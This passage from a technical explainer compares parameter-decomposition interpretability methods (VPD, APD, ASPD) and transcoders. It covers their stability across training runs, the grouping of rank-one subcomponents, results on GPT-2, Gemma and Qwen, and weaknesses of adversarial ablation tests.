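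The subcomponents VPD finds vary between training runs, even though the number is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it from five random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. For the output directions alone, it was 0.48. Transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's layers with sparse features, reached 0.81 when trained on one layer at a time.

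This disagreement weakens another of their arguments. They report that only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest version had more than one match in the largest, and take this as evidence that VPD doesn't split mechanisms. A match requires a similarity above 0.5 between output directions. If many subcomponents have no match, few can have more than one, even if VPD does split mechanisms. The steady number of subcomponents is better evidence against splitting.

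Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether a network has a single correct decomposition, since many may satisfy all their conditions. If so, each could still help predict the effects of an edit, but it would be hard to say that a particular subcomponent is one of the network's own parts.

Rank is a separate difficulty. A mechanism of rank 50 appears as 50 subcomponents, which someone then has to group. Bushnaq and colleagues do this by minimising

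Σ sᵢ · (log₂ k + α · rᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i is important and rᵢ is its total rank. Merging subcomponents that are usually important together shortens the list, but merging ones that aren't adds needless rank to many inputs. The constant α sets the balance, and they did not tune it carefully. Grouping after training also makes the ablation test stricter than it needs to be, since VPD has already tested parts of one mechanism as if each could be removed separately.

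### Larger models

VPD avoids APD's memory problem but needs a large second network to predict causal importance. This network is a transformer that takes as input the model's activations at every layer and on every token, including later ones. Its published dimensions imply that it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses.

Cao and colleagues found that VPD worked poorly on larger models. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models. They then gave another language model five text extracts, four on which one component was active and one on which a different component was active. The score is how often that language model picked out the odd extract, with 0.20 expected by chance. Their own method is activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

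| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

ASPD learns features of the model's activations and switches a component on whenever its feature is active. It minimises

‖Wx − Σ g_c · u_c(v_c · x)‖² + λ · ‖r − r̂‖²,

where g_c is now exactly 0 or 1, r is the activation vector and r̂ is its reconstruction from the features. The error comes from the output of the matrix itself and doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

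The comparison may understate what VPD can do. Cao and colleagues used the same coefficient for the importance penalty in all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as one of the most sensitive settings and recommend tuning it. But even with a more favourable threshold for counting a component as active, VPD stayed near chance on the larger models.

ASPD also drops two of VPD's conditions. Its components don't have to add up to W, and arbitrary ablations of the inactive ones don't have to preserve the output. Cao and colleagues tried both conditions and left them out because the results were mixed or worse. ASPD therefore finds components that are easier to interpret, but gives less assurance that they describe how the original weights work. Deleting its components still had specific effects. In Qwen-3-8B, deleting those most closely linked to a feature changed that feature,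 relative to others, 6.7 times as much as deleting random ones did. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9.

### Ablatable or unused?

A component may contribute to a network's computation even if the network can do without it. At (11, 10) in the three-unit network, the weights from x₁ and x₂ each raise h₂ and help close the top gate. A decomposition that treats them as separate components can pass the ablation test with either one labeled important and the other unimportant. The choice is arbitrary and could differ between training runs.

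The opposite problem arises in networks that have more mechanisms than units. Mechanisms that an input doesn't need still add small errors to the output, and these errors normally cancel. An adversarial search can remove only the mechanisms with negative errors, so the positive errors add up and change the output, even though none of the removed mechanisms was useful for that input. With a perfect search, almost every component could count as important.

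During evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues make the search use the same masks for all the texts in a batch, so that it has to find systematic faults instead of tailoring the masks to one input. Even so, the average divergence from the model's original output rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40.2 after 320. They suggest requiring only as much robustness as the intended use needs. For example, someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology needs to know that removing the relevant components doesn't affect the model's output on other texts, and can test those deletions directly.
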